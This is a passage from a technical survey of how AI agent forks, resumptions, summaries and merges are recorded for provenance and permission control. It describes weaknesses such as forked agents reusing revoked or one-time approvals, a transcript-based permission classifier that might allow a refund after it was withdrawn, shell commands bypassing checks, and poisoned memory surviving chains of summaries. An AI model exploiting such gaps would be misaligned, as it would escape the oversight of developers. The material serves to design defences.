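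Delegation can keep or narrow a capability but never widen it. If A could read the repository and send refunds of up to €50, it could give D read access alone, or let B send refunds of up to €20, but it couldn't let B send refunds of €100. Exec has no real counterpart to set-user-ID. An image can list the capabilities it needs, but the list grants nothing, except that a package the host has accepted can give the process access to a fresh private copy of the package's files. The host can also grant more authority later.

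Forking a checkpoint needs further rules, because the saved permissions may be out of date. Agent libOS does the following:

1. It gives the copied processes new identifiers.
2. It discards any actions that were still pending when the checkpoint was made.
3. It compares the saved capabilities with the source's current ones, and removes any that have been revoked, have expired or had a limited number of uses.
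4. It derives a new manifest that is no wider than the old one.
5. It reserves the copied process's budget from its current parent's budget.

Removing limited-use capabilities prevents the source and the fork from both using the same one-time approval. The agent in the ACRFence test similarly reused an approval after a restore. Removal is stricter than the approach in the laptop example, where the runtime links a restored call to the existing approval.

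The main evaluation ran 33 scripted tasks on the full system, on versions with one protection removed, and on simpler designs:

| Version | Tasks completed | Tasks safe | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 | 33 | 0 of 119 |
| No narrowing at a fork | 33 | 32 | 1 of 120 |
| No separation of memory namespaces | 33 | 31 | 2 of 121 |
| No approval check at each operation | 32 | 33 | 0 of 118 |
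| Direct tool wrapper | 30 | 13 | 20 of 29 |
| Tool wrapper with confirmation | 31 | 13 | 20 of 64 |
| Fixed list of permitted tool types | 24 | 13 | 20 of 29 |

The full system also never refused an action that it should have allowed, while the fixed list refused 15 of 24. The narrowing rule made a difference in only one task, which shows that it can stop an unauthorised action, but not how often forked agents would attempt one. No model chose the actions in these tasks. The simpler designs left out protections on purpose, so their scores don't measure real products.

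A smaller test ran a real model three times in each of four workflows, and all 12 runs were safe and successful. In one workflow, the agent had to ignore a malicious instruction from a customer, adopt a new constraint after a restart, and send exactly one partial refund with a reference number. These workflows mainly test restarts and follow-up instructions, not forks.

Another experiment compared agents that saw all their tools at the start with agents that loaded them through skills as needed. Both groups had the same limit on their authority and reached the required result in all 15 runs. The agents that loaded tools as needed used about a third fewer prompt tokens but made nearly twice as many model calls. Changing which tools an agent sees can therefore change how many tokens and model calls it uses without changing what it is permitted to do.

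*Agent libOS* acknowledges that its system isn't a kernel sandbox. If the host lets an agent run an ordinary shell, commands can bypass the system's checks and act with the host user's authority. Malicious text can still lead an agent to do something harmful that its permissions allow. The paper's tests with real models used one model configuration and a small set of tasks.

### A revoked approval after a fork

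Suppose that at 10:00 the developer gives A a standing approval to send refunds, and at 10:10 the harness saves a checkpoint. At 10:20 the developer finds a mistake in the list of affected customers and withdraws the approval. At 10:30 the developer forks the checkpoint to try another fix, and the new instance, F, tries to send a refund. F's history contains the approval but not its withdrawal.

| Where the approval is | Can F use it? |
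|---|---|
| Unix, in an open file descriptor | Yes |
| Claude Code, as a session approval, with `--fork-session` | No |
| Claude Code, as a session approval, with a rewind and then `/branch` | Only if it is still in force in that process |
| Claude Code in `auto` mode, in a user message | Possibly |
| Agent libOS, as a capability | No |

Fork can't go back to 10:10, so the nearest Unix equivalent is a process that opened a protected file at 10:00, lost permission to open it at 10:20 and forked at 10:30. Its child can still write to the file.

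With `--fork-session`, F has no session approvals, so it wouldn't have this one even if the developer hadn't withdrawn it. That is safe here, but the developer has to repeat every approval that was still valid.

In Claude Code, a user message is the riskiest place for an approval. The classifier checks the transcript, and F's transcript ends before the approval was withdrawn. It isn't clear whether the classifier treats copied messages differently, but if it doesn't, it could allow the refund. A deny rule would prevent this because it applies in every mode and is stored outside the transcript.

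Agent libOS removes the capability from F because the source no longer has it. The developer can't restore it by approving F's request, because the host has to grant a new capability first. If A had a refund pending at 10:10, the fork discards that too. F's history still contains the old approval, so F may waste part of its budget on requests that the runtime refuses. By the same rule, a permission that A received at 10:25 wouldn't pass to F, because it isn't in the checkpoint.

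Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where information came from. For F under Agent libOS, a record that did this might contain:

```
instance:      F
history from:  A's checkpoint, 10:10
permissions:   A's checkpoint, limited to what A still had at 10:30
removed:       refunds (granted 10:00, revoked 10:20)
```

A single fork time would be wrong for either F's permissions or what F has seen. If the time were 10:10, F would appear to have permission for refunds, and if it were 10:30, F would appear to have seen the developer withdraw that permission.

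## What trace and provenance formats record about lineage

Several existing formats could record agent lineage. Operating-system recorders log forks and execs, tracing tools log the steps of a request, coding agents keep transcripts, and the general-purpose W3C PROV standard describes where data came from. In the payment-service example, all of them could record that A started B, C and D, but fewer have a standard way to record that B began with A's history and D didn't.

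### Operating-system recorders

An operating-system recorder observes what programs ask the kernel to do and builds a provenance graph from these requests. The nodes are mostly processes and files, and the edges show how information passed between them. Two recorders for Linux are SPADE, which can work from the audit log, and CamFlow, which collects its data inside the kernel.

Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019), in *ProvMark*, tested how these two and a third recorder, OPUS, represent individual system calls. Their tool runs a small program that makes the call and a nearly identical one that doesn't, then subtracts the second graph from the first. Whatever remains is the recorder's account of that call. The recorders' developers helped check the results:

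| Call | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| vfork | Recorded, but with no edge from parent to child | Recorded | Recorded |
| clone | Recorded | Not recorded | Recorded |
| exec | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |

SPADE lost the vfork edge because the audit log reports a call when it finishes, and vfork keeps the parent waiting while the child runs. SPADE therefore received the child's calls before the vfork call that had created it, and left the child unconnected to its parent in the graph. Anyone reading the graph could conclude that nothing had started the child.

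SPADE can write its graphs in the vocabulary of the Open Provenance Model, which uses one relation, wasTriggeredBy, to connect a process to the process that triggered it. The relation is the same when a shell starts a web server and when a server starts its own worker, so it alone doesn't show whether the new process kept its parent's program. Chan and colleagues confirm that SPADE records exec, but their results don't show whether it represents the process before and after exec as one node or two.

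CamFlow, described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017), represents each process or file as a series of nodes, one for each state. Any information that enters a process creates a new state. Exec brings in a program file and arguments, so by this rule the process should get a new node with the same object ID and PID and a higher version number.

The versions also keep the graph free of loops. If a process writes to a pipe and then reads from it, each depends on the other. In an example from CamFlow's documentation, the process with PID 2578 writes to a pipe as version 15 and reads from it as version 16. A `version_activity` edge connects the two versions. Splitting A's entry into one from before a merge and one from after it removes a loop in the same way.

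CamFlow has a compression setting, enabled in the documentation's sample configuration, that creates a new version only when the graph would otherwise contain a loop. With this setting, a process could call exec and stay on the same version, so a reader who wants to find every program change needs to look for exec calls rather than count versions.

Recorders also differ in how they handle threads. *ProPatrol* (2018), a system for investigating attacks, treats cloning a process as an information flow because the child inherits its parent's open files, but classes cloning a thread as merely preparatory. In *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), Pasquier, Han and colleagues track individual threads and treat the process's memory as state the threads share.

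The kernel can't observe each write to shared memory, so CamFlow assumes that anything entering or leaving a process may also have entered or left the memory it shares. This avoids missing an exchange, but it also records some that never happened. An agent recorder could apply the same rule to a shared folder, but in a busy project the rule would soon connect every agent to every other.

Neither CamFlow nor SPADE has a good way to represent a restored checkpoint. The 2018 paper assumes that nobody uses checkpoints on the recorded machine, because a restore moves the system back in time, which is a problem for all provenance systems. Its example is a rule that nobody who has read the Coca-Cola recipe may read Pepsi's. A user could read Coca-Cola's recipe, restore a checkpoint from before that, and then read Pepsi's. The restored system would not detect the violation because it would have no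 record of the first read.

### Spans and links in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a model request. A span has at most one parent, and spans connected this way form a trace. A span can also link to other spans, including spans in different traces, and each link can carry labels.

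One parent is enough for starting an agent, but a merge needs links as well. When A continues with the work of B and C, the span for its next step could look like this:

```
span:    A continues after the merge
parent:  the developer's prompt
links:   B's last step  (merge: patch and message)
         C's last step  (merge: message only)
```

OpenTelemetry allows the labels in brackets but doesn't define them. Another harness might call the same link "join" or "result", and a program searching for merges would then miss it.

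OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides shared names for generative AI. A version written after release 1.36 has these fields, among others:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent's identifier |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The identifier of the conversation, session or thread |
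| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the software asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The history sent to the model, if the operator chooses to record it |

That version also lists eight standard operations. Only `create_agent` and `invoke_agent` concern whole agents, and none of the eight is a fork, resumption or merge. The identifier fields don't connect one conversation to another. The document has "Development" status, so its fields may still change.

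The agent identifier may not identify an agent instance. The example value in the conventions is an OpenAI assistant's ID, which stays the same across all of that assistant's conversations. If the harness used the name of D's definition as the identifier, every reviewer started from that definition would share it.

A resumption is also hard to spot, because A's spans keep the same conversation ID, as in an uninterrupted session. A fork into a new session gets a new conversation ID, so the ID doesn't distinguish it from an unrelated conversation. If the operator records the input messages, a reader can compare the two histories, within the limits of any transcript comparison.

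The fields are more useful for detecting a change of model. If Claude Code's safety fallback sent one of D's requests to a different model, `gen_ai.response.model` would show which model answered, provided the harness filled it in for each request.

### What Claude Code and Codex store

Claude Code records telemetry as OpenTelemetry spans and nests a subagent's work under the tool call that launched it. The span for a user prompt is `claude_code.interaction`, and the span for a tool call is `claude_code.tool`.

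This nesting can also include agents that Claude Code didn't start as subagents. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the current span's identifier to the shell commands it runs. If a command starts another Claude Code session with `claude -p` and that session also exports traces, the session's work appears under the command that launched it. An interactive session ignores the identifier and starts its own trace, so a missing parent may only mean that someone opened the session in a terminal.

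The trace doesn't always follow the order in which people resumed work, either. Anthropic describes a hook postponing a tool call until the user resumes the session. When the call runs, its spans join the trace of the turn that postponed it. If a hook had postponed A's refund until the next morning, the refund would appear in the trace of the previous day's prompt. That placement would help explain why A requested the refund, but it wouldn't show that a different run had sent it.

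Traces normally omit the text that an agent reads and writes. With detailed tracing and the right content setting, Claude Code records the full system prompt (up to a size limit) the first time a session sends it, and again after compaction. These records would show a changed system prompt, so they are some of the better evidence of a replacement under the same session ID.

The transcripts on disk contain more. In Pearce, in *Inside the subagent trace file*, a developer's inspection of version 2.1.150, each subagent has a transcript and a small companion file ending in `.meta.json`. The companion file contains:

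- the subagent's type
- a short description of its task
- the ID of the tool call that started it
- the path of its git worktree, if it had one

The tool call ID identifies the exact point in the parent's transcript where the subagent began. For D, that call contains the task message. If the reader already knows that a subagent was forked, the call shows where its copied history ends. The worktree path shows whether B could have tested its fix without C's edits in the same folder.

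The link back to the parent session is more fragile. Pearce found that the subagent's messages had a different session ID from the parent's and that the parent's ID appeared only in the folder name, so moving the file to another folder would break the link. Anthropic describes forked subagents as sharing the original session's ID, so forks may follow a different rule from the ordinary subagents Pearce examined, or the format may have changed since.

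Edits are harder to attribute because Claude Code saves the file snapshots for `/rewind` in the parent's transcript even when a subagent made the edit. To find out whether B or C changed a file, an investigator has to match the snapshot's time against the two subagents' tool calls.

By contrast, Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a reading of the program's source code, describes Codex subagents as a tree of threads. Codex saves this tree and rebuilds it when the user resumes the session. Each subagent has a parent thread ID, a depth in the tree, a role and a readable path such as `/root/schema_audit`. If that agent started a validator, the validator's path would be `/root/schema_audit/validator`.

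The call that starts a Codex subagent also has a `fork_turns` setting with three kinds of value:

| Value | What the subagent receives |
|---|---|
| `none` | The task message and no earlier turns |
| The last N turns | The task message and recent history |
| `all` | The task message and the relevant parent history |

This is closer to what a lineage record needs than anything in the OpenTelemetry conventions. If A started D with `none`, the call would record that D inherited no history, so nobody would have to infer it from a missing edge. A yes-or-no field for forks would be too simple because of the middle option. If the developer's condition about the refund was 20 turns back and B inherited only the last ten, B is a fork that never received the condition.

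However, Shi's description puts `fork_turns` in the call that starts the subagent and doesn't list it among the details attached to the subagent. Someone with only the saved tree would know B's parent and path, but would need the call to find out what B inherited.

### W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV in 2013 as a general vocabulary for provenance, with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing such as a document, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. An AI agent instance needs more than one node, because its message history is an entity, its run is an activity, and the program responsible for the run is an agent.

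Six of PROV's relations matter most for lineage:

| Relation | Connects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to entity | The first was made from the second, or is an updated version of it |
| wasInformedBy | Activity to activity | The first used something that the second produced |
| wasStartedBy | Activity to entity | The entity, called the trigger, set off the activity; the record can also name the activity that produced the trigger |
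| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent to agent | The first acted for the second, which keeps some of the responsibility |
| specializationOf | Entity to entity | The first is a more specific form of the second, as one edition is of a book |
| alternateOf | Entity to entity | Both are forms of the same thing, as two editions are |

The operations on agents map onto them roughly as follows:

| Operation | Closest relation | In the payment-service example |
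|---|---|---|
| Copy | wasDerivedFrom | B's first history was derived from A's history at the fork |
| Fresh start | wasStartedBy | A's task message started D's run |
| Replacement | wasDerivedFrom and specializationOf | The summary was derived from A's old history, and each is a specific version of A's context |
| Sharing | wasInformedBy | C's run used the memory entry that B's run had changed |
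| Resume | wasInformedBy and alternateOf | The run after the crash used the transcript that the earlier run had saved, and the two instances are forms of the same agent |
| Merge | Several wasDerivedFrom relations | A's later history was derived from its earlier history and from the reports of B and C |

PROV's alternateOf can relate the two instances of a resumed agent, because PROV lets an agent also be an entity. But the relation is weak and doesn't record which instance came first or where the second one started.

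The main difficulty is that wasDerivedFrom covers a copy, a summary and a merged history, since all three come from earlier text. An investigator looking for a lost instruction would want to check the summary first, but the relation alone doesn't identify it. PROV lets a writer add a more specific type to any relation, as CamFlow does when it records `version_activity` as a kind of wasInformedBy. Harnesses could add types such as "fork" and "summary", but PROV doesn't supply those names.

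The wasInformedBy relation also doesn't identify what passed between two runs. If C was informed by B, and E was informed by C, it doesn't follow that E received anything from B, because C might have read B's text only after writing the text that E read. PROV can represent the memory entry's version history more precisely, with an entity for each version, a wasGeneratedBy relation for the write and a used relation for each read.

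The actedOnBehalfOf relation can represent the chain of responsibility from B to A to the developer, but it doesn't list permissions. If the developer withdrew the approval for refunds at 10:20, B would still be acting on A's behalf, and the relation wouldn't change.

A fresh start is awkward to express in PROV. PROV can record that A's message started D's run, but that is also true of a fork. In a fresh start, D's history isn't derived from A's, and PROV has no relation for stating that a derivation didn't happen. A reader can't rely on a missing derivation edge to show this, as SPADE's unconnected processes demonstrate. The writer of the trace would have to add an explicit label, much like Codex's `none`.

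A shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee comparable records. Chan and colleagues point out that PROV doesn't specify how to record what an operating system does. Among the three recorders in their study, SPADE represented the renaming of a file with two nodes, OPUS used around a dozen, and CamFlow attached a new path to the existing file. Two agent harnesses could both follow PROV and still produce lineage graphs that need different queries.

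### Extensions for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for an AI agent (AIAgent), its tool executions, its model calls, and the prompt and response of each call. Each call also has a record of the model and its settings. Ordinary PROV relations connect these nodes, so a tool execution that relied on a model's answer has a wasInformedBy edge to that model call.

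Their example is a metal 3D printer that builds a part in layers. An agent chooses the settings for each layer using simulation scores and its earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect every later layer. When a decision looks wrong, an engineer can use the graph to trace it back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, then forward to the layers it influenced. The same search would work for the guide's seven-day figure.

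PROV-AGENT's design describes what an agent did in much more detail than how one agent came from another. It has no specific relation for a fork, a resumption or a merge. If agent B starts from agent A's context, B's first prompt would contain A's history, and PROV-AGENT would store that prompt, but linking it to A's history would require a general PROV relation. The first implementation records only an agent's ID and name, although the design also allows versions and settings.

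*NovaFabric* also maps its edges onto PROV and can search for chains of replays. Its replays reconstruct a recorded run, and one mode uses stored responses instead of new ones from the model. "Replay" here is therefore closer in meaning to ACRFence's use of the term than to LangGraph's.

A survey from June 2026 goes furthest in naming relations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works and settled on nine relations, sorted here by how they relate to PROV:

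| Relation | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Inherited | A step used an item |
| Generate | Inherited | A step produced an item |
| Derive | Inherited | One text came from transforming another |
| Depend-on | Specialised | Something shaped how a step went |
| Trigger | Specialised | Something caused a step to happen |
| Update | Specialised | One version succeeded another |
| Invalidate | Specialised | An item still exists, but nobody should rely on it |
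| Support | New | Evidence backs a claim or an action |
| Contradict | New | Two texts conflict |

These relations separate several things that a simpler record would combine. B's test of the payment provider contradicts the guide, so the developer could invalidate the seven-day entry in the memory store. In PROV, invalidation means that an entity no longer exists or is no longer available. The survey's version of invalidation keeps the wrong entry in the record, so an investigator can find out who used it.

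Use and Depend-on differ in the evidence they need. A read log is enough for Use, but for Depend-on someone would have to rerun C without the entry or trace the information in some other way. Wang and colleagues therefore want each edge to carry its origin:

- An instrumented edge comes from the harness.
- An inferred edge comes from a person or model that studied the run afterwards.
- A declared edge comes from the agent's own account.

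Declared edges are the weakest of the three. If a recorder attributed A's statements in B's copied history to B, it would create false edges from B to files that only A had read.

None of the nine relations is specific to copying a context, resuming a session or merging branches. Derive could cover the copied history and Trigger could cover the start of the new agent, but this mapping has the same ambiguity as PROV. The survey lists multi-agent provenance as an open problem and found far fewer works on it than on tools or memory.

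Wang and colleagues offer a test for adding a tenth relation. The new relation must let users answer a question they couldn't answer with the existing nine, and it must be distinguishable from each of them. Wang and colleagues also prefer separately named relations to a single "influence" edge with a field for its kind. They accept that both carry the same information, but think the field makes the distinctions easier to drop.

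### Formats and operations compared

In the table below, "native" means a format has a specific field, relation or event for the operation. "Expressible" means general fields can represent the operation if the writer adds a label or the reader combines several fields. For the operating-system recorders, the table uses the nearest Unix operations, and merging is absent because Unix has no call for it. The rows for Claude Code and Codex cover their subagent records, including the compaction events described earlier.

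| Format | Copy | Fresh start | Replacement | Sharing | Resume | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Native | Expressible | Native | Expressible | Absent | Absent |
| CamFlow | Native | Expressible | Native | Native | Absent | Absent |
| OpenTelemetry with the generative-AI conventions | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible |
| Claude Code | Expressible | Expressible | Native for compaction | Native for worktrees | Expressible | Expressible |
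| Codex | Native | Native | Native for compaction | Absent | Expressible | Expressible |
| W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Native | Expressible | Expressible |
| Wang and colleagues' nine relations | Expressible | Expressible | Expressible | Native | Expressible | Expressible |

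## One parent–child edge, several edge types or a set of flags

Most trace formats can express a fork, a summary or a merge only if someone adds labels, and there is little reason to add them unless someone needs them. We can test whether they are needed by encoding the payment-service example in three ways and checking which questions an investigator can answer from each. The encodings below were invented for this comparison, and no product uses them.

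The comparison needs a fixed order of events, numbered by turn in A's history:

| Turn | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | A reads the payment provider's guide, with its mistaken seven-day limit |
| 15 | The developer agrees to a refund once a fix is ready |
| 20 | A forks B and C |
| 31 | B's and C's final messages reach A |
| 32 | A starts D with the two patches |
| 38 | D's review reaches A |
| 40 | The harness replaces turns 1–38 with a summary |
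| 41 | A sends the refund, and the machine crashes |

The crash happens just before midnight and the developer resumes A an hour later, so the run before the crash (A-1) and the run after it (A-2) fall on different days. All the instances work in one folder. A, B and C also share a memory store, where A has saved the seven-day limit.

### The three encodings

The first encoding has one parent edge for each new instance:

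```
B  parent: A
C  parent: A
D  parent: A
```

The second gives every edge a type:

```
B             copied from   A-1, turns 1–20
C             copied from   A-1, turns 1–20
A-1, turn 31  merges        final messages of B and C
D             started by    A-1, turn 32
A-1, turn 38  merges        final message of D
A-1, turn 40  replaces      turns 1–38 with a summary
A-2           resumes       A-1
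A-1, B, C     share with each other   memory store
A-1, B, C, D  share with each other   folder
```

The third follows clone. Each new run has one edge, with a value for each resource:

```
      from   history   files    memory   tools    permissions
B     A-1    copied    shared   shared   copied   shared
C     A-1    copied    shared   shared   copied   shared
D     A-1    new       shared   none     new      shared
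A-2   A-1    copied    shared   shared   new      new
```

D's history is "new" because it begins with the task message. The last row assumes that the developer restarted the program without its original tool servers and approvals. All three encodings also store when each instance started.

### Five questions

| Question | Parent edge | Typed edges | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had A read when it sent the refund? | No answer | A summary of turns 1–38, then turns 39 and 40 | No answer |
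| Which approval covered the refund? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Could B's write have reached C? | No answer | Yes | Yes |
| Is A-2 the instance that ran yesterday? | Yes (wrong) | No, it resumes that instance | No, but it could be a fork |
| Which other instances carry the guide's mistake? | Perhaps B, C and D | B and C; perhaps D and A-2 | B, C and A-2; perhaps D |

The summary didn't create a new instance, so a reader can't answer the first question from the parent edge, and the flags have no row for the summary. Adding a row would also require a fifth value in the history column, because a summary is neither a copy nor new text. The typed edges show what the summary covered, but someone still has to read the summary to find out whether it kept the developer's condition.

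None of the encodings identifies the approval. The flags show that B, C and D shared A's permissions, but the developer agreed to one refund on one condition. The record needs a link from the refund to that agreement. Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker needs this kind of link.

On the third question, the typed edges and flags give the same answer, but the typed edges take more work to record. Three instances sharing a store form three pairs and four sharing a folder form six, so the two "share" lines stand for nine edges. The flags for B, C and D need only five "shared" values, but they describe sharing only with the parent. Agent E, which opens the store later from a separate session, has no parent here, so the flags can't connect it to B. Giving the store its own entry, with one edge from each instance that opens it, would solve both problems.

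The row for A-2 would look the same if the developer had forked the session with `--fork-session` instead of resuming it. A sixth column for the session identifier, with the values "kept" and "new", would distinguish the two cases, as CLONE_THREAD does for PIDs.

To answer the last question, a reader can follow the typed edges forward from turn 12:

```
turn 20   B and C copy turns 1–20       both have the mistake
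turn 31   B and C report to A-1         their messages may repeat it
turn 32   A-1 starts D                  D has it if the task message does
turn 40   summary replaces turns 1–38   A-1 keeps it if the summary does
resume    A-2 loads the summary         the same as for A-1
```

With the parent edge, B, C and D appear equally likely to have the mistake, and A-2 has no entry. The flags overstate the likelihood that A-2 has the mistake. They show its history as a copy of A-1's and have no row for the summary, so A-2 appears certain to have it.

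The model in *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) falls between a single parent edge and a set of flags. Each subagent has exactly one parent and a memory mode, which records whether it inherited all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. The memory mode is enough to separate B and C from D. The paper also notes that inherited memory is a snapshot. If the developer had corrected A at turn 25, B and C would still have the old figure, so A's current history couldn't show that they were free of the error. The paper proposes a shared log of corrections that each child checks before relying on anything it inherited.

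### The case for a single edge

A plain parent edge is simple to supply, easy for most tracing tools to draw and hard to get wrong. If a harness mislabelled B's fork as a fresh start, an investigator might clear B too early, whereas with a plain edge B would remain under suspicion.

The stronger argument is that the rest can be worked out later. B's transcript begins with A's first 20 turns, D's task message is in the tool call that started D, and Claude Code marks where it compacted a conversation. If people rarely investigate, working this out when needed may be less work than recording more about every agent.

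This fails in several situations:

- A mistake in a payment system can easily take longer to surface than the 30 days for which Claude Code keeps subagent transcripts by default.
- If the harness summarises A before the fork and nobody keeps the earlier messages, B's transcript begins with a summary and can't show what it left out.
- If B forks C before doing any work of its own, C's opening text is the same as if A had forked it.

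In each case the harness had the missing information at the time and could have recorded it in a few words.

### Experiments on finding the fault

No published experiment appears to compare a parent edge, typed edges and flags on the same failures. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete provenance chain. The nearest evidence comes from fault attribution, where a model reads the trace of a failed run and tries to identify the step or agent responsible.

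Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, come closest, because they hide one part of a trace at a time. Their workflows update a single record, such as a support ticket. In each faulty run, one of nine components chooses a valid reference to the wrong record, and a check fails several steps later. Five models had to find the step that made the wrong choice in 144 such runs:

| What the models could see | Faulty steps found, range across models |
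|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except the parent, dependency and memory-source links | 56.2–100% |
| Everything except the reference list and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Everything except the reference that was chosen | 0% |

In a related test, the models received the order, type and status of each event and the links between events, but none of the content. They identified no faulty steps. When they received only general OpenTelemetry fields, they detected nearly every failure but identified the responsible step at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

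This is the best evidence against spending much effort on edges. Hiding the links did little damage, and some models improved. But the events stayed in order, which probably made many of the links easy to guess. Order would help less with B and C, which ran at the same time from the same starting point. Zhu and Pu also hid every kind of link at once, so the experiment can't show whether one kind matters more than another.

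To test what happens when a trace doesn't contain the answer, they also built pairs of failures with different causes but identical visible traces, and told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a cause in 12.5 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. An investigator who gives a model an incomplete lineage record may therefore still get a confident answer.

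There is better evidence for recording what an agent had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with the full input to every step. Their best method that didn't rerun the system found the decisive step in 30 per cent of cases with the inputs, 19 per cent without them, and 17 per cent without the inputs or the description of the system. Most of a forked agent's input is copied history, which a "copied from" edge with a range of turns records compactly as long as the original survives.

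Reconstructing edges afterwards also helps, which supports the case for a single edge. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to read ordinary logs and infer how the steps depended on each other. Some edges came from the framework's rules, such as those linking a delegation to its execution, and others from one step using an earlier step's findings. On 184 failures, the full method found the exact faulty step 52.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 40.2 per cent with the same steps but no edges showing how errors spread, and to 36.4 per cent with neither of the method's two graphs. On the longest runs, those with 33 to 130 steps, the full method found the faulty step only 17.2 per cent of the time. People most need help with those runs, so recorded edges might be more useful there, but the experiment didn't test them.

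Scores like these need a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on its data, mainly because of how the labels were assigned. This is a bigger problem for headline scores than for comparisons between versions of one method on the same failures, as in *DeFA*.

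A direct test would use agents that fork, share files and resume. Investigators would be given the same failures in each of the three encodings, with and without the transcripts, and would list every instance whose context contained a planted mistake. The score should count both the instances they missed and those they wrongly listed.

### Experiments on contaminated context

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, damaged the information that agents extracted from files and compared each damaged run with a clean one, in 614 pairs. In 15.3 per cent of the damaged runs, the agents called the same tools in nearly the same order as in the clean run but got a wrong answer. In another 40.3 per cent, they took a different route and still got the right answer. The order of agents and tool calls is therefore a poor guide to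 whether bad information reached the result. Mazhar et al. log the material behind each output but leave tracing an error back to its source for future work.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared recording who wrote a memory entry with recording what the entry came from. Recording the writer stopped only one of three ways of getting bad text into an agent's memory, while adding derivation edges, which link an entry to its sources, stopped all three. In the hardest case, a chain of summaries, the agent reads an untrusted page, summarises it and saves the summary under its own name. A record of the writer correctly names the agent but doesn't lead back to the page. The agents followed a script, so the test shows that the mechanism works, but not how often real agents need it.

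*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports the same pattern: when false text passed through a trusted tool, labels for the immediate source failed every time, and labels that followed the text from its origin worked every time. A parent edge has the same weakness as a record of the writer, because it names the instance that started D but not the material that A put in the task message.

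Derivation edges can also lose the trail. *MemLineage* gives each edge a weight for how much the old text influenced the new, and passes on the warning only if the weight is above a threshold. In one test the weight at step k was

```
w(k) = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)
```

The fourth step has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning stays through four rounds of summarising and is dropped at the fifth, after which the entry counts as trusted. A long session that compacts repeatedly could lose a warning about the guide this way.

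Merge edges matter too, because they carry mistakes back to the parent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a group of agents as a network in which an edge means that one agent's output enters another's context. A small error initially grows if

```
β × ρ > δ
```

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts an error from another agent in one round, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. With only the parent edges from A to B, C and D, ρ is zero, because nothing returns to A. If the three also report back to A in repeated rounds, ρ is the square root of 3, about 1.7. A record without merge edges would therefore make a growing error look impossible. Xie and colleagues also built a layer that traces claims between agents and intervenes when an error spreads. It kept the final result free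 of the error in at least 89 per cent of runs, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

### Hybrid cases

Real products often combine operations, and these combinations show where types and flags each fall short:

| Case | Nearest type | What the type omits | What the flags omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta Code's default subagent | Copied from | Its own prompt, tools and model | The prompt and model, unless they have columns |
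| Codex subagent with no history | Started by | Settings that it takes from the parent | Little |
| Codex subagent with the last N turns | Copied from | Which turns, unless the edge has a range | Which turns |
| A after B and C report | Merges | Little | Every source except one |
| A after the summary | Replaces | What the summary left out | The whole event |

The second row comes from Shi, who read the Codex source code and found that a subagent takes its working folder, sandbox and approval policy from the parent's current turn, however much history it receives. The label "started by" alone would make the subagent look more independent than it is.

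The third row affects the question about turn 12. If B receives the last N of A's 20 turns, it has the guide only if N is at least 9. With N = 5, "copied from" and "history: copied" would both be true of B but would wrongly suggest that B had read the guide.

Another problem with flags is that most combinations never occur. Five resources with four values each allow 1,024 combinations, but people use only a few, and an edge type is a short name for one of those. Plan 9's manual marks some pairs of rfork flags as mutually exclusive. Similarly, according to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (2026), a Codex subagent that copies the full history must also keep its parent's agent type, model and reasoning effort.

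But the same name can mean different things in different products. A fork in Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* inherits the conversation, system prompt and tool definitions, while a Claude Code skill marked `context: fork` inherits no conversation. If the edge records a value for each resource, a reader can understand it without knowing the product's vocabulary.

Flags suit the start of an instance, when one parent passes on several resources. Types suit summaries, resumptions and merges, where the main facts are what came before and how many sources there were. A combined record for the example could look like this:

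```
start    B             from A-1, turns 1–20: history and tools copied,
                       permissions shared
start    C             the same as B
merge    A-1, turn 31  final messages of B and C
start    D             from A-1, turn 32: history and tools new,
                       permissions shared
merge    A-1, turn 38  final message of D
replace  A-1, turn 40  turns 1–38, with summary S
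resume   A-2           from A-1, last saved turn: tools and
                       permissions new
open     store M       A-1, B, C, A-2
open     folder F      A-1, B, C, D, A-2
```

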